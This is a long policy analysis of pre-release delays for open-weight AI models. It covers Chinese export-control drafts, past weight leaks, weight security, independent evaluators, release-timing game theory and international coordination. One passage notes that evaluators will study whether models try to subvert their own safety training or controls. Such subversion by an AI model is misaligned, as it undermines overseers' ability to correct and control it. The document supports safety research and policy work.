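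The main argument for restriction is that Beijing loses control of a model once it is published. After people have modified the weights and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can trace them. Cheung and Wang quote a Z.AI engineer who thinks this matters little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China with such a model, and the United States, the only country that does, already has better ones. That may be true of a large campaign against the state, but a criminal needs much less computing power. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46.

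Webster thinks a threat to Communist Party rule is unlikely to cause a crackdown. Someone might use an open model to evade censorship, but would still have to reach other people through platforms that check identities and monitor users. The best models also need expensive hardware and have some political censorship built into their weights. He considers hacking a more plausible cause, but noted in his August 17 article that even strong Chinese models had not yet led Beijing to act. Eleven days later, Z.AI published GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking than its open rivals.

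Beijing could also change course quickly after a serious incident. Meinhardt and colleagues compare this possibility to the crackdown on Chinese technology companies that began in late 2020. In December 2025, they saw no sign that a shift was imminent. By July 2026, policy analysts were warning of a shift, according to Shen (2026) in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*.

### Are tiered rules coming?

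Cheung and Wang expect that Beijing will let developers publish basic models freely, require security reviews for frontier models and keep the most sensitive ones in China. They base this on the scholars' proposals, the ministry's meetings and Yuyuan Tantian's explanations of the idea to ordinary audiences by late July. They acknowledge that the plan had not yet reached legislation.

Webster thinks Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. Xi Jinping gave a speech in favor of open source in July, but Webster points out that Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and that Chinese leaders routinely insist on both development and security without saying which should take priority. Some observers nonetheless treated the speech as a firm commitment to publishing weights.

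The October draft partly supports Cheung and Wang, because it sorts AI technology into free, restricted and prohibited categories. But they expected a security review for frontier models, and the draft offers an automatic license instead, which so far fits Webster's view better. The final list will provide the clearest evidence. If it replaces automatic licenses for the top ten models with a real review before publication, Cheung and Wang will have been largely right.

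### Why a domestic-only rule is not a safety delay

Suppose a Chinese company finishes a model on March 1 that is unusually good at hacking. Under a 60-day safety delay, selected defenders in China and abroad could use it from March 1, and everyone could download it on April 30. Under a domestic-only rule, Chinese companies could get the weights on March 1, but foreigners would get only hosted access or no access. The weights might then reach a criminal in Shanghai immediately and never be available to a hospital in Kenya.

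A safety delay is meant to keep a dangerous ability from attackers anywhere until defenders are ready, while a domestic-only rule is meant to keep an advantage from other countries. The October draft mixes these aims. The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous tools from criminals and other non-state groups, and Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) also want to prevent "the outflow of core technologies".

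The second aim was shaped largely by the case of Manus, a Chinese startup that moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. China blocked the sale in April 2026, and 荣 sees the case as an important reason for the new export controls. The dispute was over who would own the technology, which a delay before publication would not have resolved.

The draft's tests for large models are also poor at identifying dangerous ones. A small model that was excellent at designing viruses might meet none of the three conditions. A huge model would meet one through its size alone, even if it posed no unusual dangers. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the list when they are no longer advanced. A model could therefore become exportable because rivals had overtaken it, even if hospitals and software maintainers had not fixed any of the weaknesses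 it could exploit.

A domestic-only rule could still slow some foreign attackers. If the best Chinese weights stayed in China, attackers elsewhere would have to rely on weaker open models, steal the weights or get around the safeguards on a hosted model. But foreign defenders would lose the same models without getting early access. The Hugging Face team that used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, for example, would have needed another tool. To get the benefits of a safety delay, China would have to give vetted defenders abroad access during the wait and also restrict the weights at home.

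## Preventing and detecting early publication

A delay protects people only while attackers lack the model, and a model can leak before its planned release date. A model that Meta had shared only with researchers leaked in 2023, and a Mistral model leaked in 2024. Mistral blamed an employee of an early customer, and Meta's leak probably also came from someone with early access.

### How a delay ends early

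A delay can end without anyone deciding to end it in four ways:

- *Theft:* outsiders break into the developer's systems, or into those of another organization that holds a copy.
- *Leak:* an employee or early recipient passes on the weights, deliberately or by mistake.
- *Imitation:* someone trains another model on the hosted model's answers and reproduces some of its abilities.
- *Release of a sister model:* the developer publishes a smaller or related model that is almost as good at the dangerous task.

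Imitating a model gives attackers only an approximation of it, whereas theft or a leak gives them the model itself, but outsiders may struggle to tell that imitation has happened. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) records a former employee's allegation that Mistral had secretly trained a model on DeepSeek's and presented it as its own achievement. Someone who sees only the finished model would find it hard to prove or disprove the allegation.

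The developer fully controls sister models, but a rule that names only the flagship would not cover them. For example, the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published wrote almost as convincingly as the one it was still withholding. A developer should therefore test each version separately against the trigger.

### The LLaMA and Mistral leaks

On February 24, 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, a family of four language models, to researchers whose requests it approved case by case. A week later, someone posted a download link on the anonymous message board 4chan. The news site Vice concluded that the leak most likely came from someone with early access, according to Futurism's *Loose Lips*.

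The link led to a torrent, a form of file sharing in which people who download a file also share it with others. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users promptly put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face as well. CyberScoop found that the model was easy to download from several torrents, and someone had asked Meta to add a torrent link to its GitHub page.

Meta responded with removal requests, including one sent to GitHub on March 20, 17 days after the leak (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied it to a network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that most of the copied repositories infringed its rights in the same way as the original. Not all 403 necessarily contained the weights, since the request also covered pages that helped people download the model. The removals made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub but did not affect the torrents or the copies on people's own computers.

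The Mistral model appeared in early 2024, also through an anonymous post on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. Users had already tested it by then, and The Decoder reports that it matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most of their tests. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer recognize its model, but this did not stop people from running it.

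The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, discussed both leaks in its advice to the US government. MIRI (2024) concluded that there is probably no way to regain control of widely available weights unless the developer prepared the model beforehand, for instance by restricting it to particular hardware. Tse and colleagues describe related methods that encrypt the weights and release the key only to authorized machines, but nobody has demonstrated these on a frontier model.

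Preparing for a launch can also reveal a model early. Shortly before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, people noticed repositories with the model's name under accounts that included OpenAI staff. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* reports that the repositories soon disappeared, but a configuration file had already leaked. OpenAI later mentioned the leaked details in an example prompt on its launch page. If the weights had leaked in a similar way, people could have obtained the model before OpenAI planned to release it, and the delay would have ended.

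### Guarding what will soon be public

The EU's Code of Practice contains the clearest security duty for a model awaiting open release. Signatories must protect the weights from theft and unauthorized release until they publish or securely delete them, and must specify which attackers they are defending against, including insiders. The duty does not apply to models less capable than one whose weights are already public, so it mainly covers models for which a delay might matter.

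The research organization RAND offers a more detailed scale of five security levels, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer could use the scale to match its security to the attackers a delay is meant to hold back. For example, security that stops only amateurs is not enough to keep a model from organized criminals for three months.

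There is little public evidence on whether open-weight developers meet either standard. OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026) reports that hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral in May 2026 and threatened to leak them. Mistral confirmed a breach but denied that it had affected core systems or user data. The theft shows a serious weakness in Mistral's security, but it does not show that the hackers could have taken unreleased weights. There appears to be no public audit of weight security at DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI.

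A developer also has less to lose from a theft if it plans to give the model away. Anthropic would lose one of its most valuable assets if someone stole the weights of its best model, whereas a company planning to publish in ten days would mainly lose ten days of exclusive sales. That company's commercial reason for strict security weakens as the release date approaches, even though defenders may still need every remaining day.

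Launch preparations increase the risk of a leak because cloud companies and chipmakers may want a model early so that their products support it on release day. MIRI points out that weights are generally safer in fewer places. Developers could instead give these partners a file with the same structure as the model but random numbers in place of the trained weights. The partners could use it to test compatibility and speed, and anyone who stole it would not get a useful model.

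Commey's formula for the success of a defender-first window gives a rough estimate of how much leaks matter. A leak is another way for attackers to get the model, so the leak rate is added to the rate at which they find substitutes. Suppose 20 organizations hold copies, each has a 10% chance per year of leaking one, and the other values are Commey's illustrative baseline.

| Delay | Chance of a leak | Chance that defenders finish first, without leaks | With leaks |
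|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 41% | 42% | 34% |
| One year | 88% | 70% | 45% |

A long delay therefore needs much better security than a short one. The table also understates the harm, because a public leak gives the model to opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had no comparable model.

### Where someone can notice or slow a breach

The developer has the most control before a leak, when it can limit the number of copies of the weights, record every access to them and put a different watermark in each recipient's copy. After a leak, it can try to identify the source and warn defenders, but it cannot retrieve the weights.

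After a leak, the developer also has to decide whether to bring forward the official release. If it keeps waiting, attackers can use the leaked copy while hospitals and companies that obey the law go without. Publishing immediately would help those users but also make the model easier for opportunistic attackers to find. A reasonable first response would be to immediately give many more defenders hosted access. The developer should settle this plan before the closed period begins, because it may have only hours to act after a leak.

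Early recipients can reduce the risk of a leak by using the model on the developer's servers or premises and never taking a copy. The developer can also threaten leakers with heavy damages in a contract, and a watermark makes that threat more credible, but neither helps once the file is public.

Hosting sites, such as Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope, could automatically block exact copies of the withheld weights if the developer gave the sites a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. They would miss a compressed or altered copy unless they also had its fingerprint. Tse and colleagues describe methods for identifying which model an altered copy came from, but a determined uploader can defeat these methods.

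Hugging Face hosts more than 2 million models, too many for its staff to check every upload by hand. Tse and colleagues still consider distribution platforms one of the main remaining points of control after a model's release, for example through identity checks. They also note that a model's original restrictions often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. Even if a site removed every copy it hosted, people could still share the model by torrent.

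Leaks can also come from hosting sites. When Hugging Face disclosed the July 2026 break-in, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached partners' or customers' data. A developer that uploads its weights privately before launch depends on the site's security as well as its own.

Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, would rather regulate AI services and apps than model weights. He argues that providers of hosted models can monitor abuse and that existing laws already cover many harmful apps, according to The Next Web, which calls the argument self-serving. His approach would do little about an attacker who runs a leaked model privately.

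Cloud providers could slow some of those attackers, because the largest models need hardware that few people own. They can refuse to offer a leaked model as a ready-made service and suspend customers caught misusing it. But they cannot easily tell which model a customer is running on a rented machine without inspecting private data. They also have no control over attackers who own suitable hardware or rent it from a less careful company.

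### Proving that the tests came first

Anyone can see when a developer publishes a model's weights, but it is much harder to tell whether the developer first ran the tests it had promised, or whether it ignored a bad result.

Dated records would help, especially for open models. On the day it finishes testing, a developer could publish a fingerprint of the tested weights and deposit the test results with an outsider. After the release, anyone could compute the fingerprint of the downloaded weights and check that it matches. Outsiders could also repeat many of the tests. If Z.AI had published a fingerprint of GLM-5.3 on August 14, people could have checked on August 28 whether the weights had changed since then.

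A fingerprint cannot show that the developer tested the model honestly or reported every result. Someone needs to observe the work as it happens to verify that. Until recently, outside evaluators had limited freedom even when they had good access. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without its usual guardrails, but OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published account.

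In October, Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) presents this as a way for outsiders to reach conclusions from information the company cannot publish. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. But the company cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

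OpenAI followed in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out rules for the scope of their work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own safety training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

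These arrangements are narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts them with his earlier offer of "employee level" access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also thinks they fall short of that pledge, though he praises the choice of assessors. But Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under, so readers can judge how much its findings cover.

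Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that METR acknowledges some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that two companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see.

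For open weights, the most serious weakness is that these assessors cannot stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive has compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), replies that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, while the proposed assessors can only investigate and report. OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publishing their findings, and after a 30-day delay the findings would come too late for a model whose weights were released after 14 days.

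No open-weight developer is known to have given outsiders this kind of inside access for a decision about publishing weights. OpenAI has published open models, but the Apollo and Transluce pilots concern its alignment work. 东方财富网's *Anthropic兑现AI安全承诺 外部评估员获“员工级权限”审查模型风险* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta as companies METR has worked with, but lists no Chinese developer. Some open-weight developers use outside testers. Thinking Machines did so for Inkling, and DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI. Those testers can report how a model behaved, but they may never learn whether managers followed the company's own rule.

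### Whistleblowers and early penalties

Employees are often the only people who know that a company has skipped a test. California's SB 53 protects some safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the law. This may be of little use to someone working for a developer in Beijing. Employees also need to reach someone who can act before the release, which may be only days away. A developer could let its staff report directly to an outside assessor and promise to postpone publication while the assessor investigates a credible report.

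A fine usually comes after publication, but earlier penalties would make publishing harder. A hosting site could agree not to accept a flagship model until a named assessor confirmed that the promised tests were complete. Large customers could withhold payments until then. The developer could still post the weights elsewhere, but it would openly break its promise and lose money. No open-weight developer appears to have accepted such an arrangement.

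## Keeping a delay when rivals release

A promise to wait is hardest to keep when a competitor has a similar model ready. A company that waits alone may lose users and still protect nobody, because attackers can download the competitor's model instead. Its decision therefore depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

### Two developers deciding whether to wait

Suppose companies A and B have each finished an open model that is unusually good at hacking. Each can publish the weights now or wait 60 days. The scores below are hypothetical and cover everything a company cares about, including sales, reputation and the risk that someone uses its model in a serious attack.

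| | B waits | B publishes now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: 4, B: 4 | A: 1, B: 3 |
| A publishes now | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 2, B: 2 |

Both companies do best if both wait. But if A expects B to publish, A should publish too, because waiting alone would score only 1. With these numbers, A should wait only if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to wait. Two companies that would both prefer to wait may therefore both publish immediately because neither trusts the other to wait.

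Income from hosted access makes waiting easier. Suppose 60 days of sales add 1 point for developer A if competitor B also waits, but only half a point if B publishes and customers can switch to its model. A then needs only a 20% chance that B will wait for waiting to be worthwhile. Moonshot's delays of 11 and 12 days fit this pattern.

Being first can have the opposite effect. Programmers build tools around the first good open model and chipmakers adapt their products to it, so developers who publish later have to persuade them to switch. If this raises the score for publishing alone from 3 to 5, each company does better by publishing no matter what the other does. Both then publish and score 2, although each would have scored 4 if both had waited. Trust no longer helps, because A would gain by publishing even if it were certain that B would wait. Only hosted income worth more than 1 point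 would make waiting worthwhile again. Chinese developers often lack the computing power to host their models widely and want foreign users to adopt their models, so they probably gain less from hosting and more from being first than American companies would.

### The argument that mandatory delays backfire

A government could solve this problem by making both companies wait. However, Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, argues that a mandatory delay makes released models worse and less safe. The preprint's argument has five steps:

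1. Two firms start developing a model at the same time. The model improves with development time, though ever more slowly, and a better model does less harm.
2. The firm that releases first gets a share α of the market, which is more than half. The other firm gets the rest.
3. Each firm would like more time but fears that the other will release first. Both therefore release at t*, the earliest time at which going first pays as well as going second.
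4. A regulator now requires a wait of Δ between announcing that a model is finished and releasing it. Development stops at the announcement because reviewers need a fixed version to examine.
5. The firms start the clock sooner by announcing at t* − Δ. The release still happens at t*, but the model has had less development.

In the preprint's worked example, t* is the solution to:

e^(−rt*) · q(t*) · α = e^(−rt_M) · q(t_M) · (1 − α)

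Here q(t) is the model's quality after development time t, r is the discount rate, and t_M is when a firm with no rival would release. With α at 0.7 and r at 0.1, the two firms release at time 0.38. A firm without a rival would wait until 2.40, and the best release time for society is 2.64. Competition alone therefore causes an early release, with a quality of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. By Qi's reasoning, a mandatory delay of 0.19 would reduce the quality to 0.17 and lower social welfare from −0.587 to −1.144.

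The equations don't support the fifth step. A delay of Δ multiplies every payoff by e^(−rΔ), whether the firm releases first or second. Both sides of the equation shrink by the same factor, so the solution is still t*. The firms would announce at t*, when they would have released without the rule, and release the same model Δ later. Qi's appendix reaches this condition but gives the earlier date without deriving it. In the example, the delay would slightly improve welfare, from −0.587 to −0.576, because a model released that early does more harm than good.

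A waiting period could still lower a model's quality if something outside the rule fixes the release date. Suppose an American developer must wait 30 days and expects a Chinese rival, which the rule doesn't cover, to publish on June 1. To publish by then, the American developer has to stop work on its model by May 2. A delay that binds only some competitors is therefore more likely to lower quality than one that binds them all.

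### When the clock starts

Qi acknowledges that the result depends on development stopping at the announcement. If a developer can keep improving the model during the wait, the delay gives users a better model. In the example, a delay of 0.19 would raise the quality from 0.32 to 0.44. But reviewers need a fixed version to test, so a reasonable compromise is to allow only safety fixes during the wait and repeat the tests those fixes affect.

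The argument is also weaker if only the weights have to wait. A developer can launch hosted access as soon as the model is ready, so it can compete for hosted customers without rushing the model. But if the 30 days began with any hosted version, a developer might put a rough model online on day 1 and publish the weights of a much stronger one on day 30. To prevent this, the rule could tie the clock to a particular set of weights and restart it after any large gain in capability.

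Starting the waiting period when the developer completes an agreed test also removes most of the benefit of announcing early, because an unfinished model might fail the test. Developers would then have a reason to rush the test, so someone else should choose its contents and check the results.

Two other assumptions matter more for open weights. Qi assumes that a better model is a safer one, which is often true when the harm comes from a chatbot's mistakes, such as bad medical advice. But GLM-5.3 was more dangerous than its predecessor because it was better at building attacks. If a delay led to a less capable model, the harm from misuse might fall.

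The harm in Qi's model also depends only on quality, so waiting does not reduce harm by itself. The model leaves out the main reason for a defender-first window, which is to let defenders patch software and screen DNA orders while the weights are private. It also does not let a firm cancel a release after bad news during the wait, as a pre-release review would. Elsewhere in the preprint, Qi finds that a firm can benefit from releasing an AI model narrowly first and learning about its risks, although competition shortens this stage.

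### Minimum standards

Qi prefers a minimum standard, which stops a firm from releasing a model until it is good enough. If the regulator chooses the right level, both firms release at 2.64, the best time for society, and welfare rises to 0.705. Announcing early doesn't help them because they still have to meet the standard. A standard that is too strict would make them wait too long.

The standard is difficult to write in practice. Qi notes that European bodies have repeatedly missed deadlines for the AI Act's technical standards, and that a vague standard may delay releases in practice while companies argue about whether they have met it. Companies may also release first in countries that have no standard.

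For open weights, the minimum standard would have to apply to a copy of the model with its safeguards removed. More development might never make such a copy safe enough, but better defenses could make it acceptable to publish the same weights later. The standard therefore can't replace a delay meant to give defenders time. It could keep the most dangerous models private, while a delay could apply to models that pass but are still ahead of existing defenses.

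### Clauses that follow a rival's release

Some developers' commitments already loosen after a rival's release, so that they don't hold back a model when the delay would no longer help. Anthropic went further in February 2026. According to Qi, it dropped a commitment to pause development or delay deployment when its safety measures fell behind, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if its rivals kept advancing.

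If every developer has such a clause, the least cautious one determines when all of them can release. Suppose five developers hold comparable models and each independently has a 10% chance of publishing early. There is a 41% chance that at least one will do so, which frees the others from their promises and lets them say truthfully that they only followed the market. With ten developers, the chance is 65%.

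These clauses can also discourage early release. In the payoff example, being first was worth 5 points because B was still waiting. If B can publish the next day, A leads for only a day and may score close to 2. A would then rather wait and get 4. This works if B has a finished model and A knows B will respond. The clauses don't deter a company that wants publicity or influence and doesn't care how soon others follow.

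A clause could keep most of this deterrent without ending every delay at once. For example, a rival's release could halve the time remaining. If a developer had promised to wait 60 days and a rival published on day 20, the developer would publish on day 40. Defenders would keep 20 of the 40 days they expected, which might be enough to finish the most urgent patches. An outside evaluator should confirm that the two models match before the delay is shortened.

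### Getting several developers to wait

The simplest remedy is a government rule that makes every developer wait for the same length of time. Companies can't easily arrange this themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. In a letter, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

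A rule that covered open weights would meet more resistance. Meta, Google and OpenAI were among the signers of the open letter against restricting open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). An American rule would also not cover most of the strongest developers of open models, because they are Chinese.

Developers could instead sign a commitment that takes effect only after enough others have joined. Suppose six developers are invited to promise a 30-day delay for any model that beats the best open one at hacking, and the promise binds nobody until five have signed. A company can then sign first without risking having to wait alone. The threshold is hard to set, because requiring all six signatures would give each company a veto, while requiring only three could leave three competitors free to publish.

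Such a commitment needs penalties to be credible. Qi finds that firms ignore promises they can break without penalty, but that binding ones could delay release in the example from 0.38 to 2.40 and achieve almost as much welfare as the best minimum standard. The benefit is harder to achieve with more competitors. Adding a third firm to the example, without any commitments, brings release forward from 0.38 to about 0.17.

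Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, which would require the leading laboratories to take part and prove that they had slowed down. A delay in publication is easier to check than a slowdown in development, because a company could keep training a model in secret but can't secretly publish its weights. Outsiders would still struggle to tell whether a developer had tested its model honestly.

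Shared tests would help with that, although tests alone don't oblige anyone to wait. If all developers used the same hacking tasks and the same method for removing safeguards, they could agree on which models were comparable. A developer would also have less reason to publish early because of an exaggerated rumor about a rival's model.

Buyers could make waiting more profitable. Hedlin proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet criteria for performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. He also wants agencies to favor secure American open models where they need to customize a model or run it themselves. The criteria could include a 30-day delay. In the payoff example, if both companies wait, a payment worth more than 1 point to a company would make up for the advantage it loses by not releasing first. The payment would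 have less influence on a foreign developer that couldn't qualify for it.

These remedies can support each other. A shared test could determine which models have to wait, and governments could use contracts to reward companies for joining before any law requires it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Only an agreement between governments could require both American and Chinese developers to wait, and the two countries have so far agreed on much less. In late September 2026, they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical wording from both governments, and neither version mentions open weights or delays before release.

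Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The reported agreements don't cover open weights.

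The incident channel could still be useful. If American testers found that a Chinese model could disable power grids, they could warn Beijing before its developer released the weights. But the channel might be used only after something has gone wrong. For the channel to help before a release, the governments would have to agree that the planned release of a dangerous model counts as an incident, and each would have to be willing to reveal what its testers had found.

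Hedlin warns that if the United States proposes rules for open models but has no open models strong enough to be covered, China may see the rules as an excuse to hold back Chinese industry. An agreement might be easier to reach if it began with technical help. Hedlin compares sharing methods for making open models safer to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Chinese developers could use such methods without agreeing to delay anything.

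### How a frontier slowdown affects open models

Closed developers have begun to slow some of their own work. Anthropic has postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wants the time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on model capabilities to projects that include alignment. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones.

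A slowdown like this can shorten the open-weight lag. Suppose the leading closed developers would reach a certain hacking ability on March 1 and the first open model would match it on June 2, 93 days later. If all the closed developers slow down by six weeks, they reach it on April 12. If open developers keep to their schedule, the lag falls to 51 days.

Attackers who rely on open models still get the capability on June 2, so the slowdown doesn't help them directly. But defenders who would have had early access to a closed model lose 42 days of preparation. At Commey's baseline rates, their chance of finishing before attackers get the capability falls from 42% to 28%. To restore the original lag, the open developer would have to delay its release by six weeks, to July 14, which is three times as long as Z.AI delayed GLM-5.3.

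Anthropic's postponement alone won't have this effect if another closed developer reaches the same ability on March 1, since the lag starts when the first closed model reaches it. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, OpenAI also wants to slow frontier development. Google and others could still keep the original schedule, however.

Open developers may also slow down without intending to, because some improve their models by training them on the answers of closed ones. If they depended entirely on this method, a six-week slowdown at the frontier would eventually delay them by six weeks too, and the lag would return to 93 days. But they do much of their own research, so they would probably slow down by less.

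A slowdown has other benefits that the lag doesn't measure. It gives developers more time to secure closed models against theft and to study dangerous behavior before anyone has a stronger model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation to include limits on the pace of frontier development. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law could protect the defenders' head start only if it also covered the publication of weights and similar rules existed abroad.

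Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that a domestic slowdown would be enough. He thinks making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI development as soon as possible while it tries to negotiate one. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

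### Whether one defector is enough

Skeptics think any delay fails as soon as one capable developer refuses to join. Leavy (2026) criticizes Anthropic's plan in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection is especially strong for open weights, since a single release can supply attackers everywhere.

One reply is that few developers can build the most capable models, so an agreement to delay release wouldn't need many members. Anthropic describes computing power as the most important ingredient for frontier models and says democracies have a substantial lead in it. It also argues that China cannot build stronger models than the United States without American chips. Anthropic has a commercial interest in slowing its Chinese competitors, but DeepSeek's founder has also described computing power as a serious constraint.

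The reply is weaker for older capabilities. Anthropic accepts that training on the outputs of closed models can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. So a company that can't build the world's best model may still be able to match one that another developer is holding back. The longer the developer waits, the more companies could defect by releasing a comparable model.

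GLM-5.3 gives some idea of how long rivals take to release an equally capable open model. Z.AI announced it on August 14, and it was still the best open model in Epoch AI's cybersecurity index on October 16, nine weeks later. A 60-day delay would probably have kept attackers from getting an open model this capable for the full 60 days, unless someone stole the weights or a rival published sooner because Z.AI was waiting. Z.AI could have waited more than four times as long as it did before another open release made the delay pointless.
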